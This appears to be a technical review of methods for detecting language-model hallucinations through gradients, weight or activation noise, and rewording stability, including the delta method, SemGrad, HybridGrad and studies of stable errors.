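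*Mixture-of-Expert Blocks Contain Strong Hallucination Detection Signals* (2026) argues that a confident-looking answer is likely to be unreliable when epistemic uncertainty is high, and that most existing detectors mainly pick up aleatoric or total uncertainty. *From Flat Facts to Sharp Hallucinations* (2026) gives a geometric version of this idea, in which general knowledge sits in flat regions of the training loss, where a small shift in the weights produces only a small gradient. Stubborn hallucinations, which uncertainty scores miss, sit in sharp regions, where the same shift sharply increases the gradient. The paper's score measures how much the gradient changes when the vectors that represent the question at the network's input are perturbed. Measuring the change makes sense because the gradient itself tends to be small whenever a model is confident, whether right or wrong.

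In *Grad Detect*, Kamat, Blake and Werness (2026) give the most direct evidence that gradients contain information missing from the output. They tested eleven instruction-tuned models with 1 to 12 billion parameters. For each question, they took the gradient of the loss on a fixed reply, such as "Sure" or "Unfortunately", rather than on the model's own answer. They compared the gradient's direction in each layer with the average directions for questions the model had answered correctly, answered wrongly and declined to answer. A small network then learned to predict the outcome from these comparisons. On TriviaQA, the network's AUROC was 0.81 to 0.86, depending on the model, compared with 0.73 to 0.79 for the highest token probability and 0.74 to 0.81 for semantic entropy.

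The comparison gives the gradient method an advantage, because it learned from marked answers and those two scores did not. Marked answers alone probably do not explain the lead, because a classifier that Kamat and colleagues trained on hidden states reached only 0.69 to 0.77, although that classifier used only the last layer. The result supports the claim that gradients carry information about errors. However, the method uses only the gradient's direction, so the result does not test the gradient's length, which most gradient-based scores use.

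### An older score from image classification

Gradient lengths were a tool for image classifiers before anyone applied them to language models. Igoe, Chung and colleagues (2022), in *How Useful are Gradients for OOD Detection Really?*, wanted to detect images unlike those in the training data, such as a picture of a cat given to a classifier of handwritten digits. They defined a score called ExGrad:

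$$\text{ExGrad}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{Y \sim p(\cdot \mid x)}\big[\,\lVert \nabla_\theta \log p(Y \mid x, \theta) \rVert\,\big]$$

ExGrad takes the gradient of each possible label's log-probability and averages the lengths of these gradients, weighted by the probability the model gives each label. In a model with a single weight $w$ and two labels, with probabilities $p = 1/(1+e^{-w})$ and $1-p$, the two derivatives are $1-p$ and $-p$. ExGrad is therefore $2p(1-p)$, which is 0.5 at $w=0$ and 0.09 at $w=3$. Igoe and colleagues themselves doubted that the gradients contributed anything that simpler quantities did not.

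A language model has too many possible answers to average over, so the natural adaptation is to take the gradient of the log-likelihood of the answer it gave. *Gradients with Respect to Semantics Preserving Embeddings Tell the Uncertainty* explains the reasoning behind such scores. Training minimises the expected negative log-likelihood, so the expected gradient is zero at the best possible weights. If a question has only one right answer, the expectation covers only that answer, so its gradient must be zero at those weights. A large gradient would then indicate that the model has not fully learned the case.

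The reasoning fails if several answers are right. Suppose an ideal model gives 2017 and 2018 a probability of 0.5 each on the Eagles question. With a single weight, the derivatives of the two log-probabilities are 0.5 and −0.5. Their average is zero, as it should be at the optimum. But each answer's gradient has length 0.5, so the score would flag either answer even though the model has nothing left to learn.

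### From a Taylor expansion to a squared length

Grünefeld and colleagues start from a different question: how much would the answer's probability vary across all the versions of the model that fit the training data? They measure uncertainty by variance instead of entropy. For one particular answer, the outcome is yes or no, and its variance splits in two:

$$\underbrace{\operatorname{Var}[y \mid x]}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_\theta\big[p(y \mid x,\theta)\,(1-p(y \mid x,\theta))\big]}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{\operatorname{Var}_\theta\big[p(y \mid x,\theta)\big]}_{\text{epistemic}}$$

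In the Pinckney example, the probability of "fitness" is 1 in one version and 0 in the other. Each version is certain, so the aleatoric term is 0 and the epistemic term is 0.25. In the Eagles example, every version gives 2017 a probability of 0.5, so the aleatoric term is 0.25 and the epistemic term is 0. Grünefeld and colleagues prefer this split because the epistemic term in the entropy version, mutual information, has some awkward properties, such as not being highest when the model is completely ignorant.

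Computing the epistemic term directly would require many trained models. A first-order Taylor expansion avoids this by replacing the probability with a straight-line approximation around the trained weights $\theta^*$:

$$p(y \mid x, \theta) \approx p(y \mid x, \theta^*) + g^\top(\theta - \theta^*), \qquad g = \nabla_\theta\, p(y \mid x, \theta)\big|_{\theta^*}$$

Only $\theta$ varies on the right-hand side. The constants therefore drop out of the variance, leaving the variance of a weighted sum of the weights:

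$$\operatorname{Var}_\theta\big[p(y \mid x, \theta)\big] \approx g^\top \operatorname{Cov}[\theta]\, g$$

Statisticians call this the delta method. The covariance matrix $\operatorname{Cov}[\theta]$ records how uncertain each weight is and how the weights vary together. If $g = (0.3, -0.4)$ and the two weights are independent with variances 1 and 4, the result is $0.09 \times 1 + 0.16 \times 4 = 0.73$.

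The straight line is accurate only for small changes. In the one-weight model at $w=3$, the probability is 0.95. If the training data allowed anything from $w=0$ to $w=6$, the true probability could be as low as 0.50, but the line gives a range of 0.82 to 1.09. It understates how far the probability could fall when the model is confident, which is where information-based scores most need improvement.

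The covariance matrix is a bigger obstacle. For a model with 8 billion weights it has $6.4 \times 10^{19}$ entries, so earlier users of the delta method approximated it. *Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification in Deep Learning Classification by the Delta Method* (2019) estimates the matrix once, after training, from its most important directions and reuses the estimate for every prediction. *A Comparison of the Delta Method and the Bootstrap in Deep Learning* (2021) reports that three ways of estimating the matrix gave almost perfectly correlated results in two networks. The choice of estimator may therefore matter little, but all of these estimates come from the training data, which the developers of language models seldom release.

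Grünefeld and colleagues remove the matrix altogether through the isotropy assumption, that every weight has the same variance $\sigma^2$ and varies independently of the others. Then $\operatorname{Cov}[\theta] = \sigma^2 I$, where $I$ is the identity matrix, and

$$g^\top \operatorname{Cov}[\theta]\, g = \sigma^2 \lVert g \rVert^2$$

Nobody knows $\sigma^2$, but it is the same for every answer from a given model and does not change how the answers rank, so they set it to 1. Their epistemic score is the squared length of the gradient. It is 0.25 for both $g = (0.3, -0.4)$ and $g = (0.4, 0.3)$, although the variances of 1 and 4 would give 0.73 for the first and 0.52 for the second.

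This simplification removes the part of the formula that records how much the model has learned. If thousands of training documents discuss the Eagles' win, they should determine the weights involved precisely, and the full formula would give a low epistemic uncertainty even if the gradient were long. Under the isotropic score, those weights count as no better known than the ones behind an obscure name, so the score can detect missing knowledge only if training has affected the length of the gradient. There is some reason to expect that it has, because Grünefeld and colleagues cite theoretical work showing that stochastic gradient descent, the usual training procedure, tends to shrink the loss gradients of the examples it trains on but does not restrain those of unfamiliar inputs.

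### The companion score

The aleatoric term, the average of $p(1-p)$ over all versions of the model, also needs an approximation. Grünefeld and colleagues expand it in the same way. The first-order correction depends on the gap between the average weights and the trained ones, and their assumptions set this gap to zero. What remains is

$$p(y \mid x, \theta^*)\,\big(1 - p(y \mid x, \theta^*)\big)$$

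This requires the model's probability for its answer to equal the average probability over all versions. They acknowledge that this equality is false in practice, but the variance split already depends on it.

$p(1-p)$ comes from the same derivation but contains no gradient. It is an information-based score, computable from token probabilities after a forward pass. Grünefeld and colleagues also test a combination of the two scores, and any success of that combination is partly due to the output probabilities.

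The score $p(1-p)$ is 0.25 at a probability of 0.5 and falls to 0.09 at 0.9, as it should. But it is symmetrical, so it is also 0.09 at a probability of 0.1. It measures the variance of a yes-or-no outcome, and an outcome that almost never happens is as predictable as one that almost always does. This symmetry is odd for error detection, because a model that spreads its probability over many alternatives, with only 0.1 on its best token, gets the same score as one that puts 0.9 on a single token. The negative log-likelihood is 2.30 in the first case and 0.11 in the second.

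### Answers of several tokens

The probability of a whole answer shrinks rapidly as the answer gets longer, which would make gradients for answers of different lengths hard to compare. Grünefeld and colleagues therefore apply the derivation to the mean probability of the answer's $T$ tokens. If $g_t$ is the gradient of the probability of token $t$, the gradient of the mean is the average of the $g_t$, and its squared length is

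$$\lVert \bar g \rVert^2 = \frac{1}{T^2}\Big(\sum_t \lVert g_t \rVert^2 + \sum_{t \neq s} g_t^\top g_s\Big)$$

The second sum consists of cross-terms, which measure whether the same changes in the weights affect different tokens in the same way. Suppose an answer has two tokens and $g_1 = (1, 0)$:

| $g_2$ | Average gradient | Score $\lVert \bar g \rVert^2$ | Average of the tokens' own squared lengths |
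|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| (0, 1) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 | 1 |
| (−1, 0) | (0, 0) | 0 | 1 |

If the two tokens' gradients are equal, a change in the weights raises or lowers both probabilities together, and the mean changes with them. If the gradients are opposite, the changes in the two probabilities cancel and the mean stays the same. Grünefeld and colleagues see the cross-terms as an advantage because they let the score reflect uncertainty about the whole sequence. The cross-terms also require no extra computation, while computing a separate gradient for every token would take one backward pass per token.

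A score of 0 is still strange for an answer in which both token probabilities are sensitive to the weights, and it results from using the mean. The mean also hides doubtful tokens. An answer with token probabilities of 0.9, 0.9, 0.5 and 0.9 has a mean of 0.80, although the probability of the whole answer is 0.36. The score still depends on the number of tokens, $T$. If the tokens' gradients each have length 1 and are at right angles to one another, the cross-terms vanish and the score is $1/T$, so a ten-token answer gets a tenth of the score of a one-token answer.

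The aleatoric score extends more simply, as the average of $p_t(1-p_t)$ over the tokens. For the four-token answer it is 0.13.

### Is every weight equally uncertain?

The isotropy assumption is not literally true, and Grünefeld and colleagues do not claim that it is. Their first argument is that the practical alternative is worse. Without the training data, the covariance would have to be estimated from other text. Weights would then look well determined if this proxy text exercised them and uncertain if it did not, regardless of what the model had learned. As a result, the score would rise on topics missing from the proxy.

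They show the effect in small networks trained to separate points on a plane, with the covariance estimated from either the top or the bottom half of the data. The problems are symmetrical, so the average uncertainty in the two halves should be about equal. For concentric rings, the ratio of average uncertainty in the top half to that in the bottom half was 1.06 under isotropy, 0.05 with the covariance from the top half and 19.1 with the covariance from the bottom half. Isotropy did less well on XOR, in which diagonally opposite corners belong to the same class. The corresponding ratios were 1.45, 0.62 and 4.39.

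A second test used DistilBERT, a small language model, which they trained to sort messages from the 20 Newsgroups collection by topic. They estimated the covariance of its last layer from messages about science, computers, recreation, or politics and religion, and compared each resulting score with one based on all four groups together. The measure was rank correlation, which is 1 if two scores put the test messages in the same order:

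| Source of the covariance | Rank correlation with the full estimate |
|---|---|
| Sample from all four groups | 0.984 |
| Isotropy (no data) | 0.979 |
| Science only | 0.962 |
| Recreation only | 0.946 |
| Computers only | 0.928 |
| Politics and religion only | 0.920 |

Assuming isotropy worked better than using any single-topic proxy, but the gaps are modest. All the estimates include a prior that pulls them toward the identity matrix, which may help explain why every correlation is above 0.9. The bias is clearer in the averages by topic, which Grünefeld and colleagues scaled so that 1 means no distortion. The covariance from computer messages gave 0.28 for computer messages and 1.88 for politics and religion, while the isotropic values ranged from 0.75 to 1.25.

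The representative sample did better than isotropy on both measures, so the experiment is stronger evidence against using a narrow proxy than for using no proxy at all. For a language model, the proxy could be a broad collection of web text, which might resemble the real training data fairly well. Grünefeld and colleagues reply that nobody could know whether it did. Mixing topics did not reliably solve the problem in their test, since most combinations of two or three groups still distorted the averages more than isotropy did.

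Their other argument is that the covariance is close to the identity matrix in large networks. The covariance is roughly the inverse of the loss function's curvature, which in large networks is high in a few directions and close to zero in nearly all the rest. Researchers add a constant called damping to the curvature before inverting it, to keep the calculation stable. With damping of 1, a curvature of 0.01 gives a variance of 0.99, and a curvature of 1,000 gives a variance of 0.001. If almost every direction is like the first, almost all the variances are close to 1, as they are in the identity matrix. The damping can also be interpreted as weight decay, which most developers use in training. Weight decay penalises large weights and is equivalent to assuming at the outset that all weights are equally uncertain.

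Isotropy holds approximately in most directions, but a gradient may lie largely in the few where it fails, which are the directions that the training data constrain most. A gradient of length 3 in the steep direction has a true variance of $9 \times 0.001 = 0.009$, while a gradient of length 1 in the flat direction has a true variance of 0.99. Assuming isotropy gives them scores of 9 and 1, which reverses their order.

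### Comparison with Monte Carlo estimates

In very small networks it is possible to check the score against the quantity it approximates. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo draws many settings of the weights in proportion to how plausible they are given the data, and the variance of their predictions is the epistemic uncertainty. Grünefeld and colleagues compared this with their squared gradient length. They also compared it with the Laplace approximation, which uses the same Taylor expansion but takes the covariance from the measured curvature. These are the rank correlations with the Monte Carlo estimates:

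| Problem | Squared gradient length | Laplace approximation |
|---|---|---|
| Two classes, straight boundary | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Two classes, XOR | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| Two classes, rings | 0.44 | 0.46 |
| Regression, straight line | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Regression, curve | 0.81 | 0.97 |

On three problems with more than two classes, the squared gradient length reached 0.91 to 0.97.

Both methods failed on the XOR and rings problems, so isotropy was probably not the main cause. Something they share, such as the straight-line approximation, is more likely. Regression, where the network predicts a number instead of a class, gives the opposite result. On the curve, using the measured curvature raised the correlation from 0.81 to 0.97, so isotropy caused most of the error there. The steepest direction in that network had about 15,000 times the curvature of the flattest, compared with about three times in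 the network fitted to the straight line. Language models choose among tokens, so they are more like the classification problems. Grünefeld and colleagues suggest that converting outputs to probabilities hides much of the difference between weights.

The agreement also varies with the size of the network, following a rough U shape. On a rings problem, the rank correlation was 0.97 for a model with 12 weights, fell to 0.66 at about 17,000 weights, and recovered to 0.87 at about a million. The decline was uneven, with 0.68 at 1,284 weights and 0.82 at 4,612. The proposed explanation is that a tiny model has too few weights for their uncertainties to differ much, that in a medium-sized model the data determine some weights far better than others, and that in a large model the data leave most directions in weight space almost unconstrained.

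To test larger networks, Grünefeld and colleagues replaced Monte Carlo with variational inference, which fits a simple distribution to the plausible weights. The rank correlation stayed between 0.96 and 0.99 in networks with up to 67 million weights. This test is easier to pass, because the fitted distribution already treats the weights as independent, which is half of the isotropy assumption. The ordinary linear correlation fell to 0.64 at 1,284 weights, rose to 0.79 at about 266,000 and fell again to 0.70 at the largest size. These figures don't match the steady improvement with scale that the paper describes.

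The smallest language model in their experiments has a billion weights, roughly a thousand times as many as the largest network they checked by Monte Carlo. They acknowledge that the approximation is not guaranteed to hold at that size. The tests make it plausible that the score estimates epistemic uncertainty for some classifiers, but they do not establish that it does so for language models.

### Adding noise to the model

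One can also measure sensitivity to the weights by adding noise to them. If the noise is independent for each weight and has a small variance $\sigma^2$, the variance of an answer's probability is approximately $\sigma^2 \lVert g \rVert^2$, the same quantity that the isotropic score computes from one gradient. Adding noise takes more computation, but it does not rely on a linear approximation and can show whether the model would write a different answer.

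Liu, Pourreza and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Hallucination Detection Through Noise Injection*, use this approach. They treat slightly altered copies of a model as stand-ins for the other versions that training could have produced. Changing billions of weights for every sample would be slow, so they add noise to the activations, the intermediate values, in roughly the top third of the layers. This is equivalent to altering certain weights called biases. The procedure has three steps:

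1. Draw a list of random numbers between 0 and a small maximum, and add it to the activations in each of the chosen layers while the model writes an answer.
2. Repeat with fresh noise until there are ten answers, sampling tokens at a temperature of 0.5 as usual.
3. Group the final answers and compute the entropy of their frequencies.

Every chosen layer receives the same noise, because independent noise in different layers can partly cancel out. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, shared noise raised the AUROC for Llama 3.2 3B from 0.765 to 0.827, while independent noise raised it to 0.802. These figures are for the majority answer among the ten samples.

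Across six models of 2 to 13 billion parameters, noise improved the AUROC by 0.021 to 0.067 on GSM8K and by 0.010 to 0.030 on CSQA, a multiple-choice test of common sense. The improvement on TriviaQA was at most 0.019, and essentially zero for Phi-3-mini. Liu and colleagues suggest that uncertainty builds up over the steps of a worked solution, and that trivia answers are too short for this to happen. TriviaQA is also the dataset on which the squared gradient length did little better than guessing.

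Two findings suggest that extra randomness alone doesn't explain the gains. On GSM8K, adding noise at a temperature of 0.8 improved results further, while raising the temperature to 1.0 without noise did not. And when Liu and colleagues compared noise without token sampling to token sampling without noise, the entropies had a correlation of only 0.58 across questions, so the two sources of variation produced high entropy on partly different questions. The kind of noise also matters. Randomly switching off 1% of the outputs in the upper feed-forward blocks cut accuracy on CSQA from 70.1% to 67.5%, while additive noise gave 70.8%.

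These results give some support to the idea that measuring sensitivity inside the model adds to the information from sampling. They are weaker evidence that noise measures epistemic uncertainty in the strict sense, because Liu and colleagues chose the amount of noise for each model and dataset based on performance on validation questions, rather than by estimating how uncertain the weights are. When they used one relative noise level for all three datasets with Llama 3.2 3B, the gain on GSM8K fell from 0.062 to 0.034.

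### The cost of a backward pass

Noise injection needs about as many generated answers as semantic entropy. Computing the squared gradient length requires only the answer the model has already given, which explains its 46- to 107-fold speedup. On one Nvidia H100 processor, the backward pass took 0.06 to 0.15 seconds per TruthfulQA question, depending on the model, while P(True), which used five sampled answers, took 3.1 to 7.1 seconds. Neither time includes generating the original answer.

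Kamat and colleagues report that their method roughly doubles the time to process a question compared with ordinary use, or multiplies it by 1.5 if it computes gradients for only the last five layers. Memory can also be a constraint. For a model with 8 billion weights, the gradient takes up 16 gigabytes at two bytes per entry, unless the program adds up the squared entries layer by layer and discards them as it goes.

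The speedup is only over sampling. The negative log-likelihood of the greedy answer and $p(1-p)$ both use probabilities that the model has already computed while answering, so they require almost no extra computation. A gradient requires more, so it is worth computing only if it detects errors that they miss.

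## The case for gradients with respect to the meaning of the question

A long parameter gradient may mean that the model lacks knowledge, but it may also mean that the question has several right answers, as the Eagles example showed. *Gradients with Respect to Semantics Preserving Embeddings Tell the Uncertainty* makes this ambiguity its main argument against parameter gradients. It proposes SemGrad, a score computed from gradients with respect to the hidden states that encode the question's meaning.

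### The objection from several valid answers

The objection follows from the condition that the best weights for a question $x$, written $\theta^*$, have to meet. Under the true distribution of answers, $p^*$, the expected gradient is zero:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p^*(y \mid x)}\big[\nabla_\theta \log p(y \mid x, \theta)\big]\Big|_{\theta=\theta^*} = 0$$

If a question has only one valid answer, that answer's gradient must therefore be zero, but the gradients of several valid answers can cancel even if none of them is zero.

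The gradient gets longer as the number of valid answers grows. Suppose an ideal model divides its probability equally among $K$ valid one-token answers. The gradient of one answer's log-likelihood with respect to the logits then has squared length $1 - 1/K$, which is 0 for one valid answer, 0.5 for two and 0.9 for ten. The question with ten valid answers therefore gets the highest uncertainty score, even though the model has nothing left to learn in any of these cases.

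The argument assumes that training reaches the optimum for each question separately. Real training minimises the average loss over many texts with one shared set of weights, so the gradient may not be zero even for a question with a single valid answer. This weakens the original rationale for parameter gradients more than it weakens the objection to it.

Grünefeld and colleagues do not need the gradient to be zero, because they start from the variance across versions of the model. But the objection also applies to their isotropic score, because it ignores how well the training data determine the weights. The effect is different because they differentiate the probability instead of its logarithm, which multiplies the gradient by $p$. For the ideal model above, the squared length is then 0 for one valid answer, 0.125 for two and 0.009 for ten.

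### Stability under rewording

SemGrad assumes that two questions with the same meaning should have nearly the same distribution of answers. That distribution can have one peak or several. A model that splits its probability evenly between 2017 and 2018 on the Eagles question satisfies this assumption if rewording the question doesn't change the split. If rewording changes the split to 80–20, at least one of the two distributions must be wrong.

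Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *ESI*, measured this kind of stability directly, in three steps:

1. The model answers the original question by greedy decoding.
2. A program alters the question. It either asks another language model for five paraphrases or makes ten copies with small typing errors, in which each word has a 30% chance of losing one of its later letters.
3. The model processes the same answer after each altered question, and the program measures how far the token probabilities have moved.

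The measure is the Hellinger distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. If two tokens' probabilities change from 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.6 and 0.4, the distance is 0.26. The final score averages these distances, giving more weight to positions with high token entropy.

Li and colleagues tested four instruction-tuned models of 7 to 70 billion parameters. The paraphrase version had a higher AUROC than SAR, the relevance-weighted score, by an average of 0.014 on SciQ and 0.019 on TriviaQA. The gains were larger on AmbigQA (0.035) and TruthfulQA (0.037), where many questions have several valid answers. That pattern fits the theory, but the gain was also 0.033 on CoQA, where a supplied passage contains the answer, so several valid answers cannot fully explain the gains. When the program replaced a random word with its antonym, performance dropped sharply,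 which suggests that keeping the meaning constant matters.

SemGrad replaces actual rewording with a derivative. If a small change in wording moves a hidden state $h$ by $\Delta h$, the answer's log-likelihood changes by approximately

$$\nabla_h \log p(y \mid x) \cdot \Delta h$$

One backward pass gives the gradient, so nobody has to write paraphrases when scoring an answer.

This shortcut adds another isotropy assumption, this time about hidden states instead of weights. Using the size of the gradient treats all directions equally, but real paraphrases move the hidden state more in some directions than in others. Suppose the hidden state has two entries and rewording changes only the first. A gradient of (0, 1) has length 1, although no paraphrase would change the log-likelihood.

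### Finding the hidden states that encode meaning

The chosen hidden states should be similar for paraphrases of one question and different for unrelated questions. *Gradients with Respect to Semantics Preserving Embeddings Tell the Uncertainty* measures this with a Semantic Preservation Score (SPS). For each question in TriviaQA, SciQ and TruthfulQA, a language model from DeepSeek wrote five paraphrases. Two automatic judges checked a sample from TruthfulQA and accepted 90% and 99% of the paraphrases as equivalent. For layer $l$ and the token $t$ places from the end of the input, the score is

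$$\text{SPS}(l,t) = S_{\text{within}}(l,t) - S_{\text{across}}(l,t)$$

The first term is the average cosine similarity between versions of the same question, and the second is the average between different questions. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction and 0 for vectors at right angles. If the first average is 0.9 and the second is 0.6, the SPS is 0.3. Computing the SPS doesn't require answers marked as right or wrong.

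For each of the three models, the token position with the highest average SPS was the same on all three datasets. In Mistral Nemo 12B, it was the last token of the user's text. In Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 4B, it was a formatting marker that the chat template adds after the question. The marker has no meaning of its own, but it comes after the whole question, so the model can collect information about the question there.

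At these positions the SPS was close to zero in the lower layers and high across a band of layers in the deeper half. The paper concludes that the lower layers mainly encode wording. A simpler explanation for the markers is that the model gives a marker the same initial vector whatever the question, so both similarities start at 1 and their difference is zero until later layers add information from the question.

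The best single layer varied between models and datasets, so SemGrad uses the deeper half of the layers, except the last. In Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers, these are layers 17 to 31, whose states at the chosen position contain 61,440 numbers in total. The last layer's state at that position only helps to predict the next token of the input, so it does not affect the answer's tokens.

### The SemGrad formula

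SemGrad weights the log-likelihood of each answer token by the token entropy at that position, $\omega_t$. It adds the results to get a weighted sum $L$, differentiates $L$ with respect to each of the $n$ numbers $h_i$ in the chosen hidden states, and averages the absolute values:

$$L = \sum_t \omega_t \log p_t, \qquad S_{\text{SemGrad}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|\frac{\partial L}{\partial h_i}\right|$$

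Here $p_t$ is the probability the model gave to the answer's token at position $t$. The backward pass treats the entropies as constants. For example, a hidden state might have two entries and an answer two tokens. The tokens have entropies of 0.1 and 0.8, and the gradients of their log-likelihoods are (0.2, −0.4) and (1.0, 0.6). The weighted sum is (0.82, 0.44) and the score is 0.63, nearly all of it from the second token.

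Entropy weighting should reduce the influence of uninformative tokens, assuming that word endings and function words are easy to predict. Unlike SAR, it does not need a separate model to judge relevance. But the assumption fails in the example that motivated SAR, "density of an object", where "of" is the least predictable word. Entropy weighting would therefore increase the weight of a word whose weight SAR reduces.

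The weights also change the overall score, because they do not have to sum to 1. For a one-token answer, SemGrad is the token entropy multiplied by the average absolute gradient. An even split of probability between 2017 and 2018 has an entropy of 0.69, compared with 0.20 for a 95% to 5% split. SemGrad therefore contains an information-based score, which tends to rise when a question has several valid answers.

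The gradient also tends to be larger when probability is evenly split between answers. Suppose an answer's probability is $p = 1/(1+e^{-ah})$, where $h$ is a single number in the hidden state and $a$ measures how strongly the output depends on it. The derivative of the log-likelihood with respect to $h$ is $a(1-p)$, which is $0.5a$ when $p = 0.5$ and $0.05a$ when $p = 0.95$. SemGrad can rate the two cases as equally certain only if $a$ is much smaller in the evenly split one.

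The stability assumption implies that $a$ should be close to zero if the model has learned both answers. However, adding "in which season" to the Eagles question should move all the probability to 2017, so even an ideal model has to respond to some small changes in meaning. Semantic gradients are therefore valid only if the true distribution is nearly constant around the question, although the paper describes them as valid whatever the shape of that distribution.

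### Ablations

The paper tested the parts of SemGrad by changing them one at a time. Replacing the average absolute value with the Euclidean length made almost no difference. Removing the entropy weights consistently lowered the AUROC, and so did using the last token of the input instead of the position with the highest SPS. The best set of layers varied from case to case, but the deeper half gave the most stable results.

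Papernotes' *SemGrad*, a secondhand summary, lists AUROCs for Llama 3.1 8B on TruthfulQA: 0.694 for the full method, 0.690 without entropy weights, 0.691 at the last input token and 0.681 with a single layer. The summary overstates the method's speed advantage, so its other figures need some caution. If they are right, the differences are small for a test of 817 questions. The summary also reports that removing the weights lowered AUROC by 0.034 on TriviaQA. If so, the weights help more when each question has one valid answer, which would make sense because high entropy is then more likely to indicate an error.

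A further experiment computed SemGrad separately at each layer for the last five input tokens of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 4B. Hidden states with a higher SPS gave a higher AUROC, and the paper describes the correlation as strong. This supports the choice of hidden states but is weaker evidence for the theory behind it. Neighbouring layers have similar hidden states, so the data points are not independent. Hidden states that encode more of the question may also have more influence on the answer, and that influence, rather than stability under rewording, could explain the higher AUROC. The antonym test by Li and colleagues is more direct because it changes the meaning while keeping the scoring method the same.

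### ParaGrad and HybridGrad

The paper also introduces ParaGrad, which applies the same entropy weights and average absolute value to a parameter gradient:

$$S_{\text{ParaGrad}} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\left|\frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta_j}\right|$$

$L$ is the same weighted sum as in SemGrad. In the experiments, the $m$ weights $\theta_j$ are only those of the output matrix, which converts the final hidden state into logits. In Llama 3.1 8B, this matrix has about 525 million of the 8 billion weights. The paper's version of ExGrad uses the same matrix but omits the entropy weights. ParaGrad ranked first on TriviaQA for all three models, ahead of SemGrad. This is consistent with the several-answers objection, which does not apply when a question has one valid answer. The paper suggests that SemGrad is less stable on single-answer questions because its hidden states only approximate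 the meaning.

HybridGrad combines the two scores, using the mean token entropy of the answer, $\bar\omega$, to set their weights:

$$S_{\text{HybridGrad}} = \big(1 - e^{-\bar\omega}\big)\,S_{\text{SemGrad}} + e^{-\bar\omega}\,S_{\text{ParaGrad}}$$

| Mean token entropy | Weight on ParaGrad | Weight on SemGrad |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.37 | 0.63 |

HybridGrad is meant to use the parameter gradient when a question appears to have one valid answer and the semantic gradient when it appears to have several. But entropy does not show why a model's probability is spread out. An even split between two answers has an entropy of 0.69 on both the Eagles question and the Callan Pinckney question, so HybridGrad uses the same weights for both, even though the second has only one valid answer.

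The formula also adds the two scores without putting them on a common scale. If SemGrad is 0.01 and ParaGrad is 0.0001, then at a mean entropy of 0.1, SemGrad contributes 91% of the total despite having a weight of only 0.10. The main formula has no factor to compensate for such differences in magnitude. A supplementary experiment multiplied ParaGrad by an adjustable factor for this purpose, and larger factors moved the results toward those of ParaGrad alone.

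ParaGrad is probably smaller than SemGrad because it averages over the whole output matrix. Most of the matrix's entries belong to tokens with almost no probability, and their gradients are close to zero. If ParaGrad is negligible, HybridGrad is approximately $(1-e^{-\bar\omega})\,S_{\text{SemGrad}}$, which is SemGrad with a second entropy weight. HybridGrad had the highest average AUROC of the fourteen methods, but some of its advantage over SemGrad could come from this second weight. Testing that product on its own would show how much the parameter gradient contributes. Dividing each score by its typical size before adding the two would make the stated weights meaningful.

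### Running cost

Llama 3.1 8B took 0.15 to 0.21 seconds to generate an answer, and SemGrad more than doubled that time. HybridGrad's parameter gradient added only about 0.03 seconds more. The semantic gradient is slower because the software library computes derivatives for every position in the input, although SemGrad needs them for only one. According to the paper, better engineering could make it much faster. Memory use is similar to that of a training step and grows with the length of the text.

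Altering the question directly may take less computation than SemGrad. In tests on Llama 3 8B, Li and colleagues found that their letter-deleting version was four to seven times as fast as semantic entropy, while SemGrad was 1.5 to 2.9 times as fast in its own tests on Llama 3.1 8B. Li and colleagues' method also needs no access to the weights. It performed well with only the 5 to 20 most likely tokens at each position, so it could work with commercial models that return those tokens' probabilities.

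SemGrad's eleven baselines do not include the paraphrase method, but a rough comparison is possible because both papers tested Mistral Nemo 12B and marked answers with BEM. Their AUROCs for SAR also agree to within 0.006 on all three shared datasets. SemGrad scored higher than the paraphrase method on TruthfulQA (0.723 against 0.710) but lower on TriviaQA (0.824 against 0.853). The gradient therefore has no clear advantage in accuracy over the rewording it approximates, at least in this model.

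### False answers that stay the same

Like information-based scores, SemGrad cannot easily detect a misconception that the model repeats under every wording of the question. In the one-number example, the derivative $a(1-p)$ and the entropy weight both approach zero as $p$ approaches 1, whether the answer is true or false.

Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026), in *Rethinking Hallucinations*, provide evidence of how common stable errors are. They gave multiple-choice questions to 16 open models of up to 30 billion parameters and repeated each question with different prompts. On TruthfulQA, they changed the order of the worked examples before each question. Llama 3 8B Instruct answered 39% of the questions correctly on average, and its choice changed on only 17% of them. It must therefore have given the same wrong answer every time on at least 43% of the questions. On Wiki-FACTOR, where a program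 paraphrased the prompts, some errors were stable and others unstable.

These results do not translate directly to SemGrad. Reordering examples differs from rewording a question, and a model's choice can stay the same while its probabilities shift, which a gradient could detect. Ganesh and colleagues also tested perplexity and three other detection scores. On TruthfulQA, the models' average perplexity was no different for right and wrong answers, but it differed clearly between stable and unstable ones. Their conclusion that detectors measure consistency and not correctness is too general, since on Med-HALT, a medical test, perplexity distinguished right answers from wrong ones as well as stable answers from unstable ones.

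Stable errors also occur on questions with one valid answer. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, sampled 15 extra answers to each question that a model had got wrong on SciQ and TriviaQA. They called an error self-consistent if all the samples had the same meaning as the original answer. Across Llama and Qwen models of 1 to 72 billion parameters, other errors were much rarer in larger models, but self-consistent errors were not. For Llama 3.1 8B on TriviaQA, the AUROC of semantic entropy was 0.92 on the other errors and 0.52 on the self-consistent ones. Much of that drop follows from the definition, because answers that all mean the same thing have almost no semantic entropy. But the AUROC of a classifier trained on the model's hidden states also fell, from 0.93 to 0.79.

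Tan and colleagues looked for self-consistent errors by repeating the same question without rewording it. Some of these errors might change if the question were paraphrased, and a semantic gradient could detect those errors, while semantic entropy would miss them. Many may be peculiar to one model rather than common misconceptions, since Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same errors on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5 14B made self-consistent errors. Tan and colleagues did not test any gradient-based scores.

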